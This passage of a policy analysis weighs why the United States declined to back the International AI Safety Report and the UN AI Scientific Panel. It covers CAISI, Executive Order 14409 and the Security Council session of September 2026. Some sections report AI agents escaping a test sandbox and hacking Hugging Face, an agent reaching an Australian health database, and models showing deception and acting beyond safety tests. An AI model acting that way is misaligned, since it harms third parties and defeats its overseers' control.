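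Despite this remit, CAISI has worked with other governments. NIST's announcements include joint work with the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 and the Network's list of key practices for measuring AI systems. CAISI has also assessed Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. Bengio's International AI Safety Report examined uplift when it considered whether AI could help a novice build a biological weapon. If CAISI publishes good methods or results, the report can use them without any formal American involvement.

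The dates also make it unlikely that the change in remit caused the refusal. Lutnick made the change in June 2025, and a month later the British government still listed a Commerce Department lawyer as the American nominee to the Report.

White House officials have since gained more control over CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the agency about six months earlier. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials were informally reporting to a White House office in November, which raised concerns about the agency's independence. Kratsios, who told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected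 centralised international control of AI, therefore probably has more say over what CAISI's staff share with international assessors.

### Executive Order 14409 and access to the evidence

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a process for examining frontier models before their wider release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the process.

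These agencies develop classified benchmarks to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply to the government's access. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

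The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, but the administration has used compulsion elsewhere. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies also face political pressure to volunteer. Later in June the White House publicly urged Meta to join the other developers submitting models, Hale reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026).

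CAISI has separate agreements for testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The order, however, only requires the agencies in charge to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new process would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

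International assessors cannot cite a classified benchmark, but the order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some results could eventually appear in the published literature. However, officials finalised the voluntary framework in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) described the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

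The administration had tried to limit that sharing by asking developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but it had reversed the request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute hosts the Report's secretariat and tests frontier models. Of all the domestic measures, this request came closest to cutting off evidence that international assessors could use.

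The order affects what the United States could contribute to the next edition of the Report. An American nominee could return to the Expert Advisory Panel and still be unable to discuss the government's most relevant test results. The order cannot explain the refusals of February 2026, because Trump signed it four months later.

### Pax Silica and the Declaration on AI Opportunity

While the State Department distanced itself from the assessments, it worked on coalitions for trade in chips and AI. It launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain alliance, in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. At the second summit, in June 2026, Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", he said, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

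Helberg offered partners the principle of "innovation sovereignty". Under it, countries should specialise, trade with trusted partners and create conditions for companies to invest and researchers to make discoveries, rather than try to build every layer of the technology within their own borders. The deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, then attacked "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has proposed. Landau said more than 20 countries backed the initiative, so some of the 35 governments that signed may have joined later.

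The coalition has funding as well as declarations. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million, to fund a system that would certify and track shipments of chips and critical minerals, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

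This work is unlikely to have crowded out scientific assessment by taking up staff. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while the American nominee to the Report came from the Commerce Department, and reading a draft takes one official and perhaps a few colleagues. Other governments do not treat the two as alternatives. Germany, for example, helped pay for the Panel's first report and joined Pax Silica in the same summer.

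Pax Silica may have had a political effect instead. Officials can point to it as a coalition that promotes American exports and excludes China, which lets them decline UN work on AI without appearing to reject cooperation. Landau used it in roughly this way in a speech. But Landau was speaking about governance, four months after the vote on the Panel, and did not say that the coalition had influenced that vote.

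### The order to leave 66 international organisations

A rival explanation is that the administration was leaving international bodies in general, and the AI assessments happened to come up for decision during that withdrawal. If so, AI policy had little to do with either refusal.

In February 2025 Trump ordered the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported. On 7 January 2026 he acted on the results in a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

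The 66 include two scientific assessment bodies, the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which reviews research on nature much as the IPCC does on climate. Clearly the administration does not spare a body because it reviews research. But both bodies assess the environment, so officials may have been objecting to particular subjects. That would not as easily explain why Trump also withdrew from the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories.

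The stated reasons resemble what American diplomats said about the Panel a month later. The State Department called the 66 institutions redundant, wasteful, captured by opposing interests or a threat to American sovereignty, according to CFJC Today's *US will exit dozens of international organizations*. Dawan Africa's *US to withdraw from 66 international organizations* (2026) quotes Rubio complaining of a "sprawling architecture of global governance". Lovelace similarly objected to the Panel on the grounds that the UN was overreaching and that authoritarian governments might influence it.

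The memorandum does not name the Panel or the Report. The Report could hardly have been on the list, since it is a publication with a secretariat and has no member states to withdraw. The list also omits the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, although the Action Plan had criticized both. The administration evidently chose which bodies to leave, even if its general attitude was hostile.

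### Comparing the explanations

The dates help to separate these explanations. The United States let the Panel's founding resolution pass in August 2025 but opposed the Panel's members in February 2026. The Action Plan and CAISI's new remit were already in place in August, so neither easily explains the change by itself. Executive Order 14409 came too late to explain it. Pax Silica and the memorandum on the 66 organisations date from the months in between.

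| Explanation | Main document | Declining to endorse the Report | Voting against the Panel's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that assessment leads to regulation | Action Plan, July 2025 | Plausible, but no official has made the connection | Fairly strong: the US objected to UN authority over AI |
| Objection to subjects such as climate and gender | Action Plan, July 2025 | Weak: the 2026 edition concentrates on frontier risks | Moderate: the US had rejected language on gender and development |
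| CAISI's narrower remit | New mission, June 2025 | Weak: the American nominee was still listed afterwards | Very weak: governments have no seats on the Panel |
| Control of test evidence at home | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Too late, though it may limit later contributions | Too late |
| Preference for trade coalitions | Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Weak: the Report requires little staff time | Moderate: officials contrast the coalition with UN governance |
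| General withdrawal from international bodies | Memorandum, January 2026 | Moderate: the timing fits, but the Report has no membership to leave | Strong: both the timing and the language fit |

The general withdrawal is the best single explanation of the vote on the Panel. The timing could still be a coincidence, because the General Assembly had no list of members to vote on before February. Distrust of new UN bodies for AI also predates the Trump administration, since Biden's diplomats had called proposals for them premature.

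Within days of the vote, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, and it later sent an official to speak at the Global Dialogue. CAISI still works with the Network. A general withdrawal cannot explain these exceptions, which quite closely follow the Action Plan's priorities of adoption, exports, technical standards and security testing. Hostility to international bodies probably made refusal likely in early 2026, and innovation policy probably determined where officials made exceptions.

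If the United States refused mainly because of its innovation policy, Bengio's team might regain American endorsement of the Report by changing the wording or narrowing the scope. No edit would be enough if the main cause was a general hostility to international bodies.

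## The case against taking part

American officials have argued against international control of AI at summits and at the UN since February 2025, but they have not set out a full case against international scientific assessment in one place. Assembled from their speeches, the strongest version looks like this:

1. AI will decide which countries lead economically and militarily, so anything that slows American developers is very costly.
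2. The UN has neither the mandate nor the competence to deal with AI.
3. Bodies that governments create to inform them tend to end up directing them.
4. Rival governments have an equal voice in these bodies.
5. By endorsing an assessment, the United States lends its authority to conclusions it cannot control.
6. The United States can assess the risks itself.

Officials have made most of these points in public. The point about endorsement is an inference from how they treated the Report.

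### Competition and the cost of fear

JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would protect established companies and paralyse a very promising technology, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He cited an estimate of about $700 billion in AI spending in 2028, with over half of it likely to go to the United States. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". A year later in New Delhi, Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

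With that much money at stake, officials understandably worry about foreign rules, but a review of research makes no rules, so they need another reason to oppose one. Kratsios offered one in the same speech. He warned that AI could go the way of nuclear power, a source of abundance that people abandoned for decades, and he complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". If he is right, an assessment could do harm even without leading to regulation, because frightened voters might oppose a data centre or refuse to use AI.

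This is the best argument in the speeches against assessing AI risks internationally, but Kratsios gave no example of an assessment that had this effect. The Global Dialogue would not hold its first full session for another four months. An assessment could also reassure the public, and Kratsios himself named a lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States. According to the United Nations summary of the General Assembly meeting that appointed the Panel, Britain's delegate had made a similar point about trust, but he welcomed independent scientific advice as long as people could trust the Panel too.

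Some American commentators share the administration's priorities. The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, praised Vance for rejecting risk-averse European regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try things without first getting a regulator's permission. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, agreed that excessive caution holds back innovation, but quoted Vance's assurance that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". Both pieces appeared within a day of Vance's speech, six months before the UN created the Panel, so they are better evidence of support for light regulation than of opposition to scientific review.

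### National sovereignty

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". He warned governments against international efforts that are purely symbolic or that sacrifice national self-determination. Together these warnings imply that a government wastes its time if it joins a powerless body and gives up some independence if it joins a powerful one.

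The administration accepts some rules. Brookings's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks necessary and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. He wanted Americans to write the rules for the United States.

A scientific assessment mostly avoids the dilemma. The Panel cannot make a government do anything, but a ministry with no testing staff can still learn from its work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, answered the charge about sovereignty in September 2025. He said that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN's new bodies would provide platforms for cooperation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

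Steidler, in *Kratsios On AI*, welcomed Kratsios's message to the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. But if the UN cannot dictate American policy, the United States has less to fear from taking part in a review of research. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio invoked sovereignty to argue for more government involvement. He warned governments not to cede "our collective human and national sovereignty" to companies or the models they deploy, according to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

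### The UN's mandate and competence

Before the vote in February 2026, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, urged the UN to focus on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She said it should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

Under the founding resolution, however, the Panel only reviews existing research and cannot regulate or even prescribe policy. Such studies are an ordinary part of the General Assembly's work. Article 13 of the UN Charter provides for the Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation in economic, social and other fields. Summarising published research is hardly intervention in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, so Article 2(7), which bars such intervention, gives the American objection little support.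 The Panel's first report also covers human rights, one of the core missions on Lovelace's own list.

The way the Assembly adopted the resolution also counts against the objection. At the same meeting, in August 2025, American diplomats forced a vote on another text, partly because they thought it distracted the UN from its core mission of peace and security, according to the United Nations summary. They could have made the same argument against the resolution on the Panel, but they let it pass without a vote. They may not have liked the resolution, but letting it pass suggests that they did not then think the Assembly was seriously exceeding its powers by creating a scientific panel.

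Lovelace's objection is stronger against the Global Dialogue, which the same resolution created. The UN says the Dialogue is meant to discuss policy and build consensus to strengthen global AI governance. The Panel reports to the Dialogue, so a critic can reasonably say the two are not wholly separate.

Earlier American governments were more willing to discuss AI in international bodies. CSIS notes that Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration led nearly four months of negotiations on a March 2024 General Assembly resolution about AI and sustainable development. Sullivan (2024) wrote in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had turned to the Assembly for "a truly global conversation" on managing AI. A new president can change American policy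 but not the limits of the UN's legal mandate.

The charge of incompetence is harder to dismiss. The Stimson Center observed in *AI on the Agenda* that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams", while AI develops faster than diplomats can agree. In June 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told delegates that "we all know how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be", according to a UN transcript. The Panel's members avoided much of this slowness because they did not have to negotiate their text with governments, but they still plan only one full report a year.

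The Report is not a UN publication, so someone could accept everything Lovelace said about the UN's mandate and still want the United States to endorse the Report.

### From informing to directing

American diplomats gave the clearest official version of this argument when discussing military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered in October, called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The diplomats then opposed a resolution on AI in the military domain. The United States' *Explanation of vote* said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control.

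A critic can make the same argument about the Panel by quoting the people who created it and run it. In September 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the Panel and the Global Dialogue would help make AI safer and more accountable, and that "we must build coherent global regulatory frameworks". Bengio addressed the Council as the Report's chair, five months before his appointment to the Panel. He said that he and about 200 others had just called for international red lines on AI, and that governments needed "substantial visibility and control" over the technology. In June 2026 his co-chair on the Panel, Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that if science could hold together across political divides, "then governance can".

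American officials are therefore right that there is an ambition for global governance. A government that does not want global rules has some reason to be wary of an assessment whose leaders want stronger rules, even if those leaders keep recommendations out of the text. But Guterres, Bengio and Ressa cannot impose binding rules themselves. Governments would have to negotiate and accept them, and the United States could refuse even after taking part in the assessment. To support their case, officials would need evidence that assessments have led to harmful regulation, and they gave none in these speeches.

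### Rivals with an equal voice

Lovelace said authoritarian governments might use international bodies to impose their vision of "controlled surveillance societies", Newsday reported. Vance had similarly warned in Paris that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to Gizmodo. But he was talking about cheap, subsidised technology, not scientific cooperation.

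The UN's rules give America's rivals equal standing. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, and no more than two of the Panel's members may share a nationality. The United States therefore has the same number of experts as China, though it has far more of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. All members serve in a personal capacity, but a critic may doubt that experts living under an authoritarian government can contradict it as freely as American professors can contradict theirs. Ukraine's delegate raised a similar concern about the Russian member, saying that this member helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

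Two members out of 40 would still struggle to put a claim into the report against the wishes of the rest. Ressa explained that when so many experts must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. This makes it easier to keep a finding out than to force one in, so members from authoritarian countries might help to soften a passage on state surveillance. That would be a real fault in the assessment, but it would not give Beijing or Moscow authority over American AI.

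The concern is weaker still for the Report. China's nominee can only advise Bengio, who takes the final decision.

### Endorsement without control

If the United States had endorsed the Report's 2026 edition, a state legislator drafting an AI bill or a European regulator could quote its finding that tests had not ruled out AI helping a novice build a biological weapon, and add that Washington had backed the document. The administration would then have to defend or disown a sentence over which Bengio had the final say. The Report's disclaimer about governments' views would probably do little to help the administration in a political argument.

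This is a good reason not to sign a report, but not a good reason to withhold comments, because a government that comments on a draft may improve it without committing itself to the result. The United States did this with the Report in 2026, so the argument fits that decision quite well. It cannot justify opposing the Panel's members, because the Panel publishes its findings without asking governments to endorse them.

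### Assessing the risks at home

Kratsios told the Security Council that American companies were leading in making AI reliable, and that national security uses of AI by the United States would meet American legal standards for privacy and civil liberties. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

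A better version of this argument is that US officials may already know much of what they could learn from an international review of public research. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government has its own testing body and runs classified evaluations. Officials in a country without a testing body would learn far more from such a review.

The United States may gain less from the assessments than other countries do, but that alone is not a reason to refuse to take part. Britain also tests frontier models, yet it provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The Department of Justice can investigate and prosecute crimes, but that work does not measure what a model can do.

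Some heads of American AI companies also want more outside scrutiny. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for independent evaluators to have complete access to leading laboratories and for companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call, which followed several safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought the fears were overblown. Amodei's proposal does not require an international body, since the evaluators could all be American, but it counts against the idea that existing domestic oversight is enough.

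### Opposing regulation and opposing scientific review

A government can reject global regulation of AI and still support a scientific review of its risks. The United States did roughly that in August 2025, when it accepted the Panel as a non-binding scientific process. Many official statements since then concern only regulation or control.

| Statement | What the speaker opposed | Does it apply to scientific review? |
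|---|---|---|
| Vance, Paris, February 2025 | Excessive regulation and too much attention to safety | Only indirectly |
| Kratsios, Security Council, September 2025 | Centralised control and "ideological fixations", including existential risk | Partly: he dismissed a risk that assessors study |
| US diplomats, First Committee, October 2025 | UN control of AI | No |
| Lovelace, General Assembly, February 2026 | The Panel and the Global Dialogue | Yes, though she described the danger as regulation |
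| Kratsios, New Delhi, February 2026 | Global governance and a focus on "speculative risks" | Partly: he thought the focus itself did harm |
| Trump, General Assembly, September 2026 | A "globalist scheme" to control AI, and warnings of catastrophe | Partly: he rejected some experts' conclusions |
| Trump, Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Globalist regulation" | No |

Trump's Shenzhen speech is compatible with support for scientific assessment. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). To manage those elements, a government first has to find out what they are and how serious.

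Trump's September speech was more hostile to the science. He said that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all", Roytburg reported. Trump and Kratsios evidently think that many experts exaggerate the most extreme risks. That gives the administration a reason to nominate a well-qualified sceptic, who could challenge weak evidence while the Report is still in draft. Staying away would make more sense if the writers were so biased that they would ignore the sceptic, but neither Trump nor Kratsios argued that about the Report.

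## The case for taking part

Supporters of United States participation in international assessments have different reasons. Bengio wants governments to agree on the evidence. Allied governments mostly want common rules, and the heads of American AI companies want shared testing standards and a way to report incidents.

Supporters of taking part argue that AI risks cross borders, and that governments that already agree on what the evidence shows can act faster in a crisis. They also argue that a government that takes part can influence what an assessment covers, how it is worded and who writes it. In their view, the United States has the most to gain from that influence because it is home to most frontier developers, and it risks little because the assessments are not binding.

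### Bengio's argument for a wide consensus

When the Report's 2026 edition came out without American endorsement, Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The argument makes most sense as one about trust, since another government's backing doesn't make a finding truer. Few ministers can judge a study of virology protocols themselves. If the United States, China and the European Union all accept a statement, a minister elsewhere has less reason to suspect that one of them shaped it to gain an advantage.

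Bengio also thinks there is now more for governments to agree on. Several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and he pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. The Report's writers found that researchers largely agree on the core findings, such as criminal groups' use of AI in cyberattacks. Researchers still disagree about the most extreme risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. An administration that agrees with LeCun could still accept most of the Report's findings on cyberattacks.

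*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), made a similar case before the Panel existed. It argued that governments need a shared scientific understanding to coordinate on AI, and that no single institution could provide it. It proposed a broad process led by the UN and a narrower yearly assessment of advanced AI led by independent scientists. Governments now have roughly that arrangement. It suits a country that distrusts the UN, because such a country can support the Report and ignore the Panel.

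### Risks that cross borders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Other cases crossed borders. In September, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

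The United States also faces risks from foreign models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, among the models that have acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Bengio told the Security Council that AI posed a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

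This premise is well supported, but it doesn't by itself justify scientific assessment. American companies build so much of the most advanced AI that Washington could reduce much of the world's exposure on its own. Australia's officials needed prompt notice from OpenAI more than they needed a review of the literature. The case for assessment is stronger where the evidence is scattered across countries. An American official who wants to know how well safeguards work in general would benefit from tests by British, Chinese and Singaporean researchers, and someone has to combine those results.

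### Speed in a crisis

Kraus warns that governments that do not prepare together may have to act under intense time pressure, without the infrastructure and trust needed for an effective response. Suppose a company's AI agents disrupted hospitals in several countries. Ministers might have to decide within hours whether to disconnect services or ask another government to have a model shut down. If their advisers had already agreed on what agents can do and how often monitoring fails, they could skip the argument about whether such an attack was possible.

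That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. As the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel's experts published a brief describing the July attack on Hugging Face. Two months is quick for a group of 40 scientists, but far too slow to help anyone respond to an attack. Governments also still lack some basics, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Bengio asked for one in his speech to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

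An annual assessment can prepare officials for a crisis, but during one they would need a direct channel to other governments. The argument from speed therefore supports incident reporting more strongly than it supports the Report or the Panel.

### American influence on the founding of the IPCC

The best historical evidence that a participant can shape an assessment comes from the IPCC. In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned that greenhouse gases could cause unprecedented warming. Two UN agencies and an international council of scientists then set up a small advisory group whose members served as individuals, much as the Panel's members do.

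Agrawala (1998) traces the American reaction in *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department took the warning seriously and were open to an international convention, but officials at the Department of Energy distrusted conclusions from scientists who did not answer to governments. The agencies compromised on a new assessment in which governments would take part, and American diplomats pressed for it at the World Meteorological Organization. In 1988 that organisation and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC with governments as its members. An American official became the first chair of the panel's working group on policy responses.

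The Reagan administration helped give governments the control over IPCC reports that they still have, a more lasting gain than a change of wording. The precedent is relevant to the Trump administration because parts of the Reagan administration were suspicious of the science, and officials who feared what independent scientists might say chose to change the institution from the inside.

But the precedent has limits, because the United States had this influence by acting while the institution was being designed. The comparable moments for the AI bodies were the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the negotiations over the Panel in 2025. American diplomats took part in both, and neither body gives governments control over the text. The next good opportunity for a government that wants more control over the Panel is the General Assembly's review of the UN's digital agreements in 2027–28.

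American influence at the founding of the IPCC did not keep later American governments satisfied with it, and the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2026. Not everyone would welcome the same kind of influence over AI assessments, because governments that can approve a summary line by line can also weaken it.

### What endorsement adds to comments

A government that takes part in the Report today has less influence over it than the United States had over the IPCC, because its nominee can only advise Bengio.

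The 2026 edition shows that a government can try to influence the text without endorsing it. Commenting on the drafts gave American officials a chance to correct errors or challenge weak evidence, though nobody outside the process can tell how well this worked.

The possibility of endorsement could give a government's comments more weight. Writers who hope to keep an important government's support may take its objections more seriously, even though the rules don't require it. But if American officials had already decided not to sign, the writers had no such reason to accommodate them.

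US endorsement also gives readers information. The US government probably knows more than any other about American companies' unpublished tests. If it backs an assessment, an official in a country with no testing body can infer that it has read the text and found nothing it needs to disown. This inference is weak because the Report carries a disclaimer about governments' views, but readers could not draw it at all from a list of anonymous comments.

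The argument from influence mainly supports nominating someone and commenting on drafts, while Bengio's argument about consensus supports endorsement. A government that cares only about influence could reasonably take part without endorsing, as the United States did in 2026.

### The most to correct and the most to explain

The United States has an unusually strong interest in accurate assessments because so many of them concern American products. When the Panel's experts wrote about the July attack, they described to an international audience how OpenAI, an American company, lost control of its agents. If they had made a mistake, foreign regulators and customers could have repeated it, and OpenAI would have suffered most of the harm.

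Companies can correct some mistakes themselves, and several of them review drafts of the Report. But a company has an interest in how readers judge its products, and it usually doesn't know what its rivals have found in their tests. A government can compare results from several developers. CAISI could tell the Report's writers whether a weakness that one company disclosed also appears in other American models, if its agreements with the companies allow it. That contribution would be hard to replace, but it doesn't help with the Panel, which has no formal round of government review. Officials could still publish evidence for the Panel's members to use.

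Staying out of international assessments does not keep an incident secret. The administration may prefer that some facts stay out of international reports, because explaining a failure invites criticism and information about a weakness can help an attacker. But Hugging Face published its own account of the attack, and the Panel's members wrote their brief without Washington's support.

### An assessment binds no one

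NBC News reported that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called it "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into AI regulation. He is right about the Report and the Panel, neither of which has the legal power to regulate AI.

Governments pay for information that doesn't bind them, such as weather forecasts and economic statistics, because it helps them decide. A scientific assessment can help in the same way, which answers the sceptics' objection that taking part can't achieve much if it commits nobody to anything. The more serious objection is political, because others can quote a finding against the government once it has endorsed it. Submitting comments carries very little of that risk.

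### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on AI and international security during the General Assembly's high-level week. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council was an appropriate forum because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more accessible for both harmful and peaceful purposes.

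Four outside speakers addressed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Their requests ranged from common measurements to legal controls. The table sorts the requests that Xinhua and Stanciuc reported.

| Speaker | Assessment and measurement | Sharing information | Oversight and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents | A shared reporting mechanism | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
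| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Rapid incident reports; secure channels for warnings about threats | Meaningful human control over advanced AI |
| Amodei | Systems that let states assess frontier capabilities; common tests for misuse and loss of control | Notice of incidents that matter for global security | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways to verify them |
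| Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring incidents | Full records of what agents did | A legal duty to share those records |

Delangue's company had been the victim of the July attack, which gave weight to his request for the agents' full records. But he also warned against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. Kratsios had made a similar complaint in New Delhi, but Delangue drew a different conclusion from it. He thought the main danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and he wanted more disclosure and more open-source tools.

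Responding for the United States, Kratsios argued that fears about control did not justify pausing AI or restricting it through a new system of global rules (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

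That last warning leaves some room for cooperation, since dialogue that stays clear of governance may be acceptable. Kratsios's quoted objections address Bengio's request for licences fairly directly, but they give no reason to reject a common method for measuring what a model can do, unless he believes that shared measurement will itself become a step towards control.

Most American allies spoke about rules, which made that belief easier to hold. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He then urged countries to write rules together within the UN, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua's Chinese service in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the companies' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are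 right". He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards. Roytburg reported that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures before the session, without support from the United States or China.

Barrot's remark about pace supports assessment, since governments cannot match the pace of AI development to their understanding of risk unless someone tracks that understanding. But he and Miliband presented it as part of a case for regulation. An ally that wanted the United States to endorse the Report would probably do better to ask only for the endorsement.

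### What the companies want from Washington

The executives' appearance at the UN is weaker support for the Report and the Panel than it may seem. In the press accounts, no executive asked the United States to endorse the Report or drop its opposition to the Panel. Altman and Amodei wanted governments to test models and exchange warnings, which people who write scientific assessments don't do.

Altman came closest to asking for a shared assessment in July 2026. In a Financial Times article he proposed a forum that would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The United States would lead it, and countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. The proposal might appeal to an administration that likes coalitions under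 American leadership, but readers in other countries could doubt how impartial the analysis would be.

Altman has also asked for much stronger institutions. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that in New Delhi in February he suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules for the most advanced systems, including testing standards and incident reports, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

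Oversight by such an agency would go far beyond reviewing research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a system in which developers would notify their government before training a frontier model and might eventually need its approval. Auditors would receive reports on how data centres use their chips, and regulators could block a model's release. An international agency would monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system could lose access to advanced chips. Bengio's team has none of these powers. But Belfield expected the team's reports to inform the wider regime, so an official who opposes that regime has some reason to be wary of them.

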